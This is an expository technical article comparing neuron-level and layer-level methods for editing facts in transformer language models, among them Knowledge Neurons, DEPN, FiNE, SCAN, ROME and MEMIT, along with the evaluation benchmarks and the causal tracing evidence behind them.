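# Using the correct answer to locate and edit facts in language models: neurons, layers and batches compared

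## What it means to edit a fact by working back from the answer

Knowledge editing means changing individual facts in a trained language model without retraining it. A model learns from text that stops at some date, and it keeps giving the answers that were right then, such as the name of a president who has since left office. Retraining a large model to correct one answer takes a great deal of compute. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a few new examples) takes less, but it tends to disturb facts that should stay the same. Many editing methods therefore look for a small part of the model that matters for one fact and change only that part.

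Some methods for editing facts in a language model start from the probability of an answer at the model's output and work backwards. For example, a model that has learned where the Space Needle is gives a high probability to "Seattle" after the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of". Some of these methods look for the weights (the model's learned numbers) that produce the current answer, and others calculate what those weights should produce to get a different answer. They work at very different scales. Knowledge Neurons, from Dai, Dong and colleagues' *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), changes the weights attached to a handful of neurons. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from Meng, Bau and colleagues' *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), changes one layer. Its successor MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues' *Mass-Editing Memory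 in a Transformer* (2022), writes thousands of facts into several layers at once.

### How a transformer arrives at an answer

All three methods edit transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers called the token's hidden state. The hidden states then pass through a stack of blocks. BERT-base, the small model in the Knowledge Neurons experiments, has 12 blocks, while GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in most of the ROME experiments, has 48.

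Each block makes two additions to every hidden state. The first comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens (in GPT-type models, only from earlier ones). The second comes from the feed-forward layer, a small two-matrix network that processes one token position at a time. Because both results are added to what was there before, the hidden state after layer *l* is a running sum:

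h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here *a* is the contribution of attention and *m* is the contribution of the feed-forward layer. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) describe this sum as the residual stream, a shared vector that each module reads from and writes to. After the last block, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

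In the Space Needle prompt, the final token is "of", which tells the model nothing about towers or cities. Whatever the model knows about the Space Needle has to enter the sum somewhere and reach that last position through attention. Editing methods of this family mostly bet that it enters through the feed-forward layers. Leaving out normalization and constant terms, such a layer computes

m = W · f(W_in · h)

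The matrix W_in expands the hidden state, typically to four times its length. The function *f* then leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and moves negative ones to zero or close to it. The output matrix W returns the result to the original length. In BERT-base, the vector goes from 768 numbers to 3,072 and back to 768. The values between the two matrices are the layer's neurons.

### Two ways to read the layer as a memory

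The formula allows a rearrangement that has shaped the whole field. Multiplying W by the vector of neurons gives the same result as taking each column of W, scaling it by the activation of one neuron, and adding up the scaled columns:

m = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

Each neuron thus has its own column in the output matrix, its value slot, which is added to the hidden state in proportion to the neuron's activation. This follows from the algebra alone, so it holds even for an untrained network. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) gave empirical evidence about what the matrices do in trained networks. They interpret the first matrix as detecting patterns in the text and the second as storing what should follow each pattern, much as a dictionary pairs a key with a value.

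They tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. They sampled ten neurons from each layer, 160 in all, and collected the 25 training passages that activated each neuron most strongly. Graduate students in language processing then looked for recurring patterns in the passages and found at least one for every neuron. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial. For example, one neuron in the first layer responded to passages ending in the word "substitutes". In the higher layers, they more often concerned a topic, and one neuron in the last layer responded to passages about television shows.

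The value slots gave a more mixed result. Geva and colleagues converted each slot into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether its top word matched the word that followed in the neuron's strongest passage. In the lower ten layers it almost never did. In the upper layers the rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still a small minority. Single slots also did not usually decide the output. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any of its slots. These findings support the picture of a memory, but they give much less support to the simplest version of that picture, in which one neuron holds one fact.

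Researchers still use this decomposition. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same sum and compares the slots with sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that break a model's activations into features people can interpret.

Meng and colleagues read the same matrix differently when they designed ROME. They treated the key as the entire vector of neuron activations that enters W when the model processes a subject, and the value as the entire vector that W returns. W then acts as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s in which one matrix stores many pairs of vectors on top of one another. Benz and colleagues note that the per-neuron reading gives a fixed number of keys, one for each neuron, while the per-layer reading allows infinitely many.

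If facts sit in value slots, an editor should change only a few columns of W. But if they are associations spread through the matrix, the editor should adjust all of W slightly, so that one key returns a new value while the other keys return nearly what they did before.

### What counts as a successful edit

Editing papers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) defines the task as a constrained optimization problem. The edited model should give the new answer on every prompt that asks about the chosen subject and relation, and exactly the original model's answer on every other prompt.

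Nobody can check the second condition in full, since there is no end to the other prompts. Taken literally it is also too strict. If a country gets a new president, the answer to "Which party does the president belong to?" may have to change too, and Wang and colleagues list the handling of such consequences as a separate criterion, portability. In practice most experiments sample a few prompts of each kind and report three measures:

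- **Efficacy**: whether the edited prompt now gives the new answer.
- **Generalization**: whether other wordings of the same question give it too.
- **Specificity**: whether other facts have stayed as they were.

(The survey calls these accuracy, generality and locality.) In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues illustrate them with an edit that makes Michael Jordan a baseball player. The question "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" tests generalization, and "What sport does Kobe Bryant play?" tests specificity. The model fails the specificity test if it now answers "baseball" for Bryant.

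A method can do very well on two of these measures and still fail badly on the third. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the edit succeeded on 100% of the edited prompts and 96.6% of the rewordings, but the model kept the right answer for closely related subjects only 10.3% of the time. They therefore combine the three numbers in a harmonic mean, which a single low value drags down. Fine-tuning scored 25.5, barely above the unedited model's 23.6.

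Much of the published evidence comes from two test sets. The older one, zsRE, began as a question-answering collection, and its records contain true facts. One record contains the question of what year the Panzer 58 entered service, the answer 1958, a rewording of the question, and an unrelated question about the end of an Australian strike. An edit succeeds if the right answer becomes the model's top prediction.

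The unrelated question is the weak point of zsRE. It comes from a random record, but edits tend to damage subjects close to the edited one. In the ROME experiments on GPT-2 XL, seven editing methods all scored between 23.2% and 24.9% on zsRE specificity, against 24.2% for the untouched model, so by this measure none did noticeable harm. But on a test with neighbouring subjects, one of the seven, MEND, which trains a small auxiliary network to produce weight changes, cut the share of correct preferences from 78.1% to 37.9%.

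That harder test is CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for ROME. It contains 21,919 records, each with a false fact to write into the model. Record 1067, for example, moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The facts are deliberately false because earlier research had found that editing tests often used new answers to which the model already assigned a high probability, which made editing look easier than it was.

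| What the prompt tests | Prompt | Wanted after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The headquarters of Gazi University is in | Glasgow |
| Generalization | Gazi University is headquartered in | Glasgow |
| Specificity | Agricultural Bank is headquartered in | Ankara |
| Consistency of longer text | The headquarters of Gazi University is surrounded by restaurants including | A continuation that fits Glasgow |

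Each record has two rewordings and ten neighbouring subjects. The neighbours share the old answer and come from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Gazi University's neighbours include the Turkish Red Crescent and a football club, which are also based in Ankara. The model probably represents them in similar ways, so an imprecise edit is likely to change its answer for them to Glasgow as well.

On CounterFact, an edit counts as effective if it leaves the new answer more probable than the old one, even if some third word is more probable than both. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL already gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of cases. A high efficacy score on CounterFact is therefore a weaker result than the same score on zsRE, where the new answer must be the most probable.

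### Top-down, bottom-up, and two uses of the answer

In their survey, Wang and colleagues sort editing methods into three broad groups. Some keep new facts in an external memory, some retrain the model under constraints, and some locate and modify a small set of its existing weights. They divide the last group into "groundtruth-based" and "prompt-based" methods. Groundtruth-based methods work top-down, starting from the correct answer at the output and going back to the weights. Prompt-based methods work bottom-up, corrupting or changing the prompt and observing what happens inside the model.

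The survey classes ROME's editing step as top-down and causal tracing, the experiment that led to ROME's choice of layer, as bottom-up. Causal tracing begins at the prompt, by corrupting the subject and then restoring one internal state at a time, but it measures how far the probability of the stored answer recovers. Both halves of ROME therefore depend on the answer, so calling them top-down or bottom-up doesn't help much in distinguishing them. It is more informative to ask what a method uses the answer for, because the "groundtruth-based" label covers two different uses.

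One job is locating the part of the model to change. The relevant answer is the one the model gives now, "Seattle" in the running example. Knowledge Neurons raises one neuron's activation from zero to its normal level and adds up the effect on that answer's probability. DEPN, also on the survey's list, scores neurons in a similar way to find those that hold private information. ROME and MEMIT use causal tracing to locate layers. DINM, a method on the same list for removing toxic behaviour, is the exception because it finds its layers by comparing the model's representations of toxic and non-toxic text.

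The other job is writing, which means calculating the new content from the new answer. Suppose we want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME uses gradient descent, a long series of small corrections, to search for a target vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's normal output for the subject. ROME then changes the weights so that the layer produces this vector itself. MEMIT runs a similar search for every fact in a batch. PMET and EMMET, two later methods in the survey, refine the way ROME and MEMIT turn such targets into weight changes. Knowledge Neurons does no search at this stage. It subtracts the vector that represents the old answer in the model's vocabulary from each chosen value slot, and adds a multiple of the new answer's vector.

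The notation makes the two jobs easy to confuse. Dai and colleagues write y* for the correct answer that the model already knows. In the survey's general formulation, y* is the answer the model should give after the edit, but the survey also uses y* when describing how Knowledge Neurons finds its neurons.

Wang and colleagues also mistakenly describe the quantities that Knowledge Neurons scores as individual weights of the feed-forward layer. Dai and colleagues define them as intermediate neurons, and the method varies each neuron's activation from zero to its normal level. A feed-forward layer of BERT-base has 3,072 of these neurons, while its output matrix alone has about 2.4 million weights. Activations also change with every prompt, while weights stay the same until somebody edits them. Knowledge Neurons scores activations, then edits the weights in the value slots of the neurons with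 high scores.

The survey also misstates the order in which MEMIT edits layers. Meng and colleagues calculate the updates in ascending order, whereas the survey says that MEMIT shares its update among layers "in a top-down manner" so that later changes do not affect layers it has already edited. Ascending order is what protects those layers, because a change to one layer alters the input of every layer above it. In GPT-J, MEMIT edits layer 3 first, measures the activations again, goes on to layer 4, and finishes at layer 8. MEMIT does start at the top when it computes the target vector. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that MEMIT computes this vector at the last layer of the range and then distributes the required change over all the layers in it.

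All of these fact editors calculate what to write for each fact, but only the neuron methods also locate the weights to change each time. Meng and colleagues chose ROME's layer using traces averaged over 1,000 facts, then used layer 18 of GPT-2 XL for every edit. MEMIT also uses a fixed range of layers for each model. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) ran it with layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J and 5 to 10 in a LLaMA model.

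A preset layer can differ from the one that causal tracing picks for a particular fact. Benz and colleagues used ROME to change Elon Musk's birthplace in GPT-2 XL from South Africa to Germany. They edited layer 17, the default in EasyEdit, a widely used library of editing methods, although causal tracing for this fact picked layer 7. The edit still changed the model's answer to "Germany", and editing layer 7 instead gave qualitatively similar results.

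## The view that a fact can be edited through a few neurons

The case for editing single neurons rests on the layer's output being a sum of value slots. If a few slots supply most of what makes BERT-base answer "Dublin", an editor can rewrite those and leave the other 3,000 or so in the layer unchanged. Four slots hold 3,072 of the model's roughly 110 million weights. A change this small has few ways to disturb other facts, and a researcher can inspect every neuron involved.

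### Scoring one neuron

In Knowledge Neurons, Dai and colleagues begin with a cloze prompt, a sentence with a blank where the answer belongs. For the fact (Ireland, capital, Dublin), the prompt is "The capital of Ireland is ___". BERT learned by filling in such blanks, so it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability for the blank. The method measures how much the probability of "Dublin" depends on each feed-forward neuron at the blank.

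The gradient measures how much the probability would rise if the neuron's activation rose slightly, but it can understate the neuron's contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with a function that equals its input up to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. Moving the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so a method that uses only that gradient gives the input no credit for the increase. A neuron that has already raised the probability of "Dublin" close to 1 could get a low score for the same reason.

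Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to take the gradient at many points between a baseline and the actual value and add up the results. Dai and colleagues use zero as the baseline. If the neuron's normal activation is *w̄*, its attribution score is

Attr(w) = w̄ · ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

where P(αw̄) is the probability of the correct answer with the neuron held at a fraction α of its normal activation. They approximate the integral with 20 equal steps:

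Attr(w) ≈ (w̄ / 20) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₂₀)

Here g₁ is the gradient at the first step, g₂ the gradient at the second, and so on. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%.

As a small example, suppose a neuron's normal activation is 2.0 and we use four steps. We hold the activation at 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 in turn, and find gradients of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.05. These add up to 0.20, so the neuron's score is (2.0 / 4) × 0.20 = 0.10.

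Integrated gradients add up to the total change in the output, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. When only one neuron changes, its exact score is therefore the answer's probability with the neuron at its normal activation minus the probability with the neuron at zero. The score in the example means that switching the neuron off would lower the probability of "Dublin" by about ten percentage points, perhaps from 0.60 to 0.50.

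The actual computation probably differs slightly from this. BERT-base has 36,864 feed-forward neurons at each position, and Dai and colleagues report that processing a fact with nine prompts took 13.3 seconds on average. That is far too little time for a separate 20-step run on every neuron, so they presumably raised many neurons' activations together. If so, the scores divide the effect of a joint change among the neurons, and one neuron's score may not match the effect of switching off that neuron alone.

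### From scores to about four neurons

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues keep the neurons whose score exceeds 0.2 times the highest score. If the top neuron for the Ireland prompt scored 0.30, the cutoff would be 0.06, and they would keep the neuron in the example.

Some neurons that pass may respond to the prompt's grammar or vocabulary and have little to do with Ireland. To remove them, the method repeats the scoring with other wordings of the same fact and keeps only the neurons that pass for most wordings. The wordings come from ParaRel, a collection of expert-written prompt templates. After dropping relations with fewer than four templates, Dai and colleagues had 34 relations with an average of 8.63 templates each, which produced 253,448 prompts for 27,738 facts.

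They first required a neuron to appear for more than 70% of the wordings, then moved this threshold in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons for a relation was between two and five. This gave 4.13 neurons per fact. That figure mostly reflects the range they chose and doesn't measure how many neurons a fact needs.

Dai and colleagues compared the attribution score, which uses the correct answer, with a baseline that ranks neurons by activation alone. With the attribution score, two facts about different relations shared only 0.09 neurons on average, against 1.92 with the baseline. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23, against 2.85. The attribution score evidently picks neurons that are more specific to each fact, although an overlap of 1.23 out of about four suggests that some of them serve the relation as a whole. Most of the neurons it picked were in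 the top layers of the model.

The neurons also responded to sentences from outside ParaRel. Dai and colleagues collected text from the Bing search engine and masked the answer where it appeared. Average activation was 0.485 for sentences that originally contained both the subject and the answer, 0.019 for sentences with only the subject, and −0.018 for random sentences. In the Ireland case, sentences in which Dublin was described as the country's capital produced the highest activations, around 6. A tourist blurb that mentioned both Ireland and Dublin but not the capital produced −0.30.

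### Switching the neurons off and rewriting them

If these neurons matter for the answer, changing them should change its probability. Setting their activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31.17%. The same operations on the baseline's neurons lowered it by 1.47% and 1.27%, respectively. These are relative changes, so a 29.03% drop would take a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43. The neurons influence the answer, but it keeps most of its probability when they are set to zero. This influence does not show that the neurons store the fact, and later researchers have tested that separately.

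To update a fact, Dai and colleagues first discard any neuron that 10% or more of the facts with the same relation share. They then change the value slot of each remaining neuron:

new slot = old slot − e(old answer) + 8 · e(new answer)

The vector *e* is a word's embedding, its entry in the model's vocabulary. BERT scores each possible word by comparing its embedding with the final hidden state, so a slot that contains a large multiple of the embedding of "London" raises that word's score whenever the neuron is active. Most of the chosen neurons lie near the top of the model, where few later layers can alter this effect.

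Dai and colleagues sampled ten facts per relation and tried to replace each answer with a random one of the same type, such as another city for a city. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases. In 48.5%, the old answer was no longer the top prediction, though sometimes a third word replaced it. The same change to randomly chosen neurons never succeeded, and it displaced the old answer in 4.7% of cases. Edits of this kind worked only on the right neurons, and even there nearly two thirds failed. The researchers present the experiment as a proof of concept and suggest that rewriting more neurons would raise the success rate.

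They also tried to erase whole relations that often involve personal information. For each relation, they collected the neurons of all its facts, kept the 20 that appeared most often, and set their value slots to zero. They measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the right word. A perplexity of 100 is roughly as bad as guessing among 100 equally likely words.

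| Erased relation | Perplexity on that relation | Rise in perplexity on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 (+106.6%) | 1.1% |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 (+36.7%) | 4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 (+128.2%) | 4.3% |
| Work location | 58 → 140 (+141.2%) | 10.1% |

The erasure mainly damages the intended relation, but the absolute numbers are less impressive. BERT was already very bad at predicting birthplaces and occupations, so there was little knowledge to erase. It was good at predicting citizenship, and still predicted it much better than the other relations after the erasure.

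### Removing a phone number

Deletion is the more natural use when the model should never have learned the target. Language models can memorize names and phone numbers from their training text, and developers often discover the leak only after training. *DEPN* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) adapted the neuron score to this problem.

A phone number spans several tokens, while Knowledge Neurons scores a single word. The probability of the whole private string is the product of its tokens' probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on. Wu and colleagues therefore add up a gradient for every token *i* at each of 20 steps *j*:

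Score(w) = (w̄ / 20) · Σⱼ Σᵢ (1/Pᵢ) · ∂Pᵢ/∂w

Dividing a probability's gradient by the probability gives the gradient of its logarithm, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The score therefore measures how much the neuron raises the log-probability of the complete string.

When there are many strings to erase, DEPN selects neurons for each string according to their scores. It combines the neurons selected most often into a single list for the whole batch and fixes their activations at zero, which has the same effect as erasing their value slots.

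Wu and colleagues tested the method on BERT-base after further training on the energy company Enron's emails, which a US regulator had made public. They measured leakage by exposure, which is based on the true phone number's rank when all possible numbers are ordered by the probability the model assigns them. Exposure is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities minus the base-2 logarithm of that rank, so each one-point drop means that the true number has moved twice as far down the list.

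When DEPN switched off 200 neurons, average exposure for 20 memorized phone numbers fell from 15.74 to 9.78, so a typical number ranked about 60 times lower among the candidates. Perplexity on other Enron emails rose only slightly, from 3.07 to 3.11. Finding and editing the neurons took 2.4% as long as training on the emails. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what a model can learn from any one example, reduced exposure much further, to 3.12, but it raised perplexity to 5.43 and took longer than ordinary training. A BERT model that had never seen the emails had an exposure of 1.58, so DEPN left much of the leak in place.

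The control experiments also weaken the case for selecting neurons carefully. In one comparison, switching off as many random neurons as DEPN did lowered exposure from 15.54 to 12.48, slightly more than half of DEPN's reduction, without raising perplexity. Selecting neurons with the single-token score from Knowledge Neurons lowered exposure to 10.75.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. In one test, the phone numbers followed "Contact me at" in the training data. Exposure fell from 12.52 to 9.77 with that prompt, but only from 13.41 to 12.96 with "My phone number is". DEPN selects neurons by votes across different private strings. Unlike Knowledge Neurons, it does not limit the selection to neurons shared across rewordings of a prompt.

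Switching off neurons also works poorly on many items at once. When Wu and colleagues switched off 2,000 neurons for 1,000 private items, average exposure fell only from 8.32 to 8.03, while perplexity rose to 3.81. But exposure fell more in a larger model. In BERT-large, which had memorized the phone numbers more thoroughly, switching off 400 neurons cut exposure from 18.10 to 7.63.

### Learning what to write into the slots

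Adding a word's embedding to a few slots worked poorly on larger models. In *Precise Localization of Memories*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Knowledge Neurons on GPT-J, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3. In all three, the edited model gave the desired answer less often than the unedited one. Their method, FiNE, still targets individual neurons but changes how they are located and edited.

Its locating step needs no gradients. Because the hidden state is a running sum, every value slot adds something directly to the model's final score for each word in the vocabulary. Pan and colleagues calculate this contribution for a neuron *i* and a token *t* of the old answer as

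c = nᵢ · (U wᵢ)ₜ

where nᵢ is the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, wᵢ is its value slot, and U is the matrix that converts the hidden state into vocabulary scores. One ordinary run of the model is enough to score every neuron. The price of this speed is that the formula leaves out anything a neuron does indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. An attribution score based on the final probability includes those effects.

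For each token of the old answer, FiNE keeps the five neurons with the highest contributions, which comes to about 20 per fact. It skips the last three layers because changes there damage the model's language. When Pan and colleagues allowed edits in those layers, a fluency score that penalizes repetitive text fell from 567 to 411 in LLaMA-3.

The chosen neurons often have a readable meaning. For the fact that the actress Pooja Hegde is an Indian citizen, the top neuron in GPT-J is in layer 17, and its slot favours words such as "Delhi", "Gujarat" and "Mumbai".

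In the editing step, FiNE uses gradient descent to learn a separate vector to add to each slot. Optimization stops when the new answer's probability reaches 0.9, or after 50 steps. One penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions at earlier points in the prompt. Another discourages repetitive text like "Los Angeles Los Angeles Los Angeles", which the edited model otherwise produces. In LLaMA-2, an average edit changes about 97,000 weights, compared with 45 million for ROME.

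Pan and colleagues tested these edits on a set of counterfactual facts drawn from Wikidata. The following results are for LLaMA-3 with 8 billion parameters, in percent:

| Method | Edit succeeds | Works with another name for the subject | Other facts about the subject unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 23.1 | 23.1 | – |
| Knowledge Neurons | 17.1 | 18.1 | 82.6 |
| ROME | 99.4 | 74.6 | 41.9 |
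| MEMIT | 99.1 | 72.6 | 39.5 |
| FiNE | 100.0 | 89.6 | 90.5 |
| FiNE with random neurons | 100.0 | 79.0 | 84.1 |

(The 82.6 for Knowledge Neurons means little, because a method that rarely changes anything also rarely breaks anything.)

The last column is the best evidence for fine granularity. One example changes the occupation of the actress Jean Smart from voice actor to cello teacher. LLaMA-2 gave Smart's birthplace as the Czech Republic after the ROME edit and Hungary after the MEMIT edit, but still gave it as Seattle after the FiNE edit.

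However, CounterFact tests a different kind of specificity with its neighbouring subjects. Nearly all the prompts here keep the subject and change the relation, and only 0.9% change the subject. A neuron that promotes "Delhi" and "Mumbai" probably helps the model recall the citizenship of many people besides Pooja Hegde, so questions about those people would be a harder test for FiNE than questions about Hegde's own birthplace.

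I think the most surprising result is the one for random neurons. Every edit on LLaMA-3 still succeeded, and other facts about the subject survived twice as often as with ROME. On GPT-J, random neurons did worse, with 85.6% success against 99.8%. Random neurons had never worked in the BERT experiment, but there the editor added a fixed embedding. Gradient descent can apparently learn a vector that works with almost any small set of neurons. The results therefore support making small edits more strongly than they support the particular choice of neurons. That choice helps most when a question uses another name for the subject.

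An even smaller edit can work. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) attached one extra neuron to each of three language models and trained only that neuron's weights. This was enough for typical edits, even though some of the texts were long. The paper's explanation is that the new neuron does not have to store the whole fact, since the rest of the model already supplies most of what it needs. But because the neuron is new, its success is not evidence of where the old fact was stored.

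A small change to the weights can also affect much of the model. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, applied neuron-level attribution after editing and compared successful edits with failed ones. Across several editing methods, attention in the middle and later layers contributed most to promoting the new answer, while attention and feed-forward layers together suppressed the old one.

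A short list of neurons may also miss a second pathway to the same fact. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) reports that models that process both images and text can hold knowledge about one entity in separate pathways for the two kinds of input. An edit that works when a question combines a picture and text can then fail when the two are presented separately.

### Replacing neurons with sparse features

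An ordinary neuron also often responds to several unrelated things, so rewriting its slot affects all of them. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *SCAN* by editing the features of a transcoder, a separately trained network that imitates a feed-forward layer. Its training penalizes activity, so that only a few of its many intermediate values, called features, are active at once. Ideally each feature stands for a single concept. The transcoders for Qwen3-8B have 163,840 features per layer, and each feature has a decoder vector that serves as a value slot.

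SCAN locates a fact by building an attribution graph for the old answer. It runs the prompt through the model, records the active features in every layer, and estimates how much each feature *u* affects each later feature *v* and the answer itself:

effect of u on v ≈ z(u) · ∂M(v)/∂z(u)

Here z(u) is the activation of *u* and M(v) is the activation of *v*. This is a single gradient multiplied by an activation, the shortcut that integrated gradients were meant to improve on, but calculating exact effects for so many pairs would cost too much. With all the direct effects in a matrix A, the effects that pass through one intermediate feature are in A², those that pass through two are in A³, and the total is

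B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. SCAN then prunes the weakest connections and discards any feature that no longer influences anything.

Many of the remaining features are too general. Liu and colleagues compared prompts about the native languages of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes and Arend Lijphart, who both spoke Dutch. Both prompts activated a feature in layer 24 whose decoder vector favours "Korean", "Japanese" and "Indonesian". The feature seems to represent languages in general, so editing it could change the answer for both people.

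They therefore keep only features active at the last token of the subject's name. To check this rule, they measured the overlap between the features of two prompts, which is the number of shared features divided by the number found in either set. With all the features in the Qwen3-8B graphs, two wordings of the same fact overlapped by 0.258, less than the 0.297 for prompts about different facts. With only the subject's features, the overlap was 0.594 for the same fact and 0.162 for different facts. The filter serves a similar purpose to the comparison of rewordings in Knowledge Neurons, and the unfiltered figures show why some such step is necessary.

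The edit itself leaves all of the language model's weights unchanged. Gradient descent adjusts the decoder vectors of the selected features until the new answer becomes likely, and SCAN stores the adjusted vectors. When a later prompt arrives, SCAN builds an attribution graph for it and compares its features with those of the stored edits. If the overlap exceeds 0.25, it adds the difference between the new and old decoder vectors to the hidden state:

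Δh = Σ z(u) · (new vector(u) − old vector(u))

Liu and colleagues use 200 features for Gemma2-2B, 300 for Qwen3-8B and 450 for Llama3.1-8B. These are a tiny share of the available features, but more than the handful of neurons that Knowledge Neurons uses.

They then made 1,000 edits one after another. On CounterFact with Llama3.1-8B, SCAN reached 100% efficacy, 86.7% generalization and 95.1% specificity. MEMIT scored below 1% on all three. AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT that limits updates to directions meant to spare existing knowledge, reached 97.65%, 39.55% and 45.85%. On Qwen3-8B, SCAN scored 100%, 98.25% and 92.95%. Models edited with SCAN also kept their scores on six general benchmarks through 3,000 edits, while the scores of those edited with MEMIT fell towards zero after 2,000.

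Sparse features explain only part of these very strong results. MEMIT and AlphaEdit add every edit to the same weight matrices, whereas SCAN stores its edits separately and uses one only when a prompt matches it. GRACE, an older method that also keeps edits outside the weights, reached 100% efficacy and 99.8% specificity in the same Llama test, but its generalization was 1.0% because it seldom matched a reworded question to the stored edit. Keeping edits separate seems to protect the other facts, while the features let SCAN match reworded questions to the edited fact. However, SCAN needs a separate attribution graph for every question to determine whether an edit applies.

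## The view that a fact is one association in one layer

In ROME, Meng and colleagues treat a fact about a subject as one key-value pair in the whole output matrix W of a feed-forward layer. Every neuron can take part in every pair, so the researcher has to choose a layer and a token at which to read the key, rather than look for a few neurons that hold the fact.

Meng and colleagues propose an account of how GPT-type models recall facts. When GPT-2 XL reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve the information they store about the Space Needle at the last token of its name. Each of these layers adds information to the hidden state there. Attention in higher layers then copies the accumulated information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts "Seattle".

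They also conjecture that any layer in this middle range could store any fact equally well, because earlier research found that changing the order of a transformer's layers has little effect on its behaviour. ROME depends on this conjecture because it writes the new fact into only one layer, although their measurements suggest that several layers contribute to recalling a fact.

### Tracing the answer through the model

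The evidence for the middle layers comes from causal tracing, which runs the same prompt through the model three times:

1. **Clean run.** The model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the vectors that represent the subject at the model's input. The model loses much of the information about which subject the prompt names, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
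3. **Restored run.** They add the same noise, but at one token and one layer they put the saved clean state back. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

Two differences summarize the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.35 when we restore one state in the corrupted run. The total effect is 0.50 and the indirect effect of that state is 0.25, so restoring it recovers half of the probability that the noise removed.

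Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already predicted correctly, with ten samples of noise for each. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the corrupted ones, and they report a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a state near the end of the prompt in the last layers recovered much of this, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there. More surprisingly, restoring a state in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name also had a large effect. The strongest effect there was at layer 15 (counting from 0), where the average indirect effect was 8.7 points, nearly half of the total.

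A hidden state contains everything that earlier layers have added to it, so this result alone doesn't show which kind of layer matters. To find out, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of only the feed-forward layers or only the attention layers. At the last subject token, the average indirect effect peaked at 6.6 points for feed-forward layers and 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where its effect peaked around layer 32.

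For these comparisons they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. Restoring the output of a single feed-forward or attention layer generally had a negligible effect, which they took as a sign that the information accumulates over several layers. The feed-forward peak they report at layer 17 is therefore the joint effect of restoring layers 13 to 22.

Meng and colleagues also restored a hidden state at the last subject token while holding the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. This suggests that the early states matter because the middle feed-forward layers process them, whereas the later states already contain the result. They saw no such change when they froze attention instead.

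Some facts do not fit the average pattern. When GPT-2 XL names the developer of Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", and when it places the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric in Tokyo, "Electric" hardly matters. ROME always edits at the last token of the subject, so for facts like these it edits at a token that the trace does not show to be decisive.

### How precisely tracing picks out a layer

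The noise itself may exaggerate the peak. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with a gentler corruption that replaces the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, so that the model still receives an ordinary sentence. In GPT-2 XL, tested on 145 pairs of prompts, the feed-forward effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise. With swapped subjects the peak was barely visible, and it was two to five times lower across different settings.

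Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's internal workings because the model never saw noisy inputs in training. But they do not conclude that the original result is an illusion, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping produced a sharper peak than noise did.

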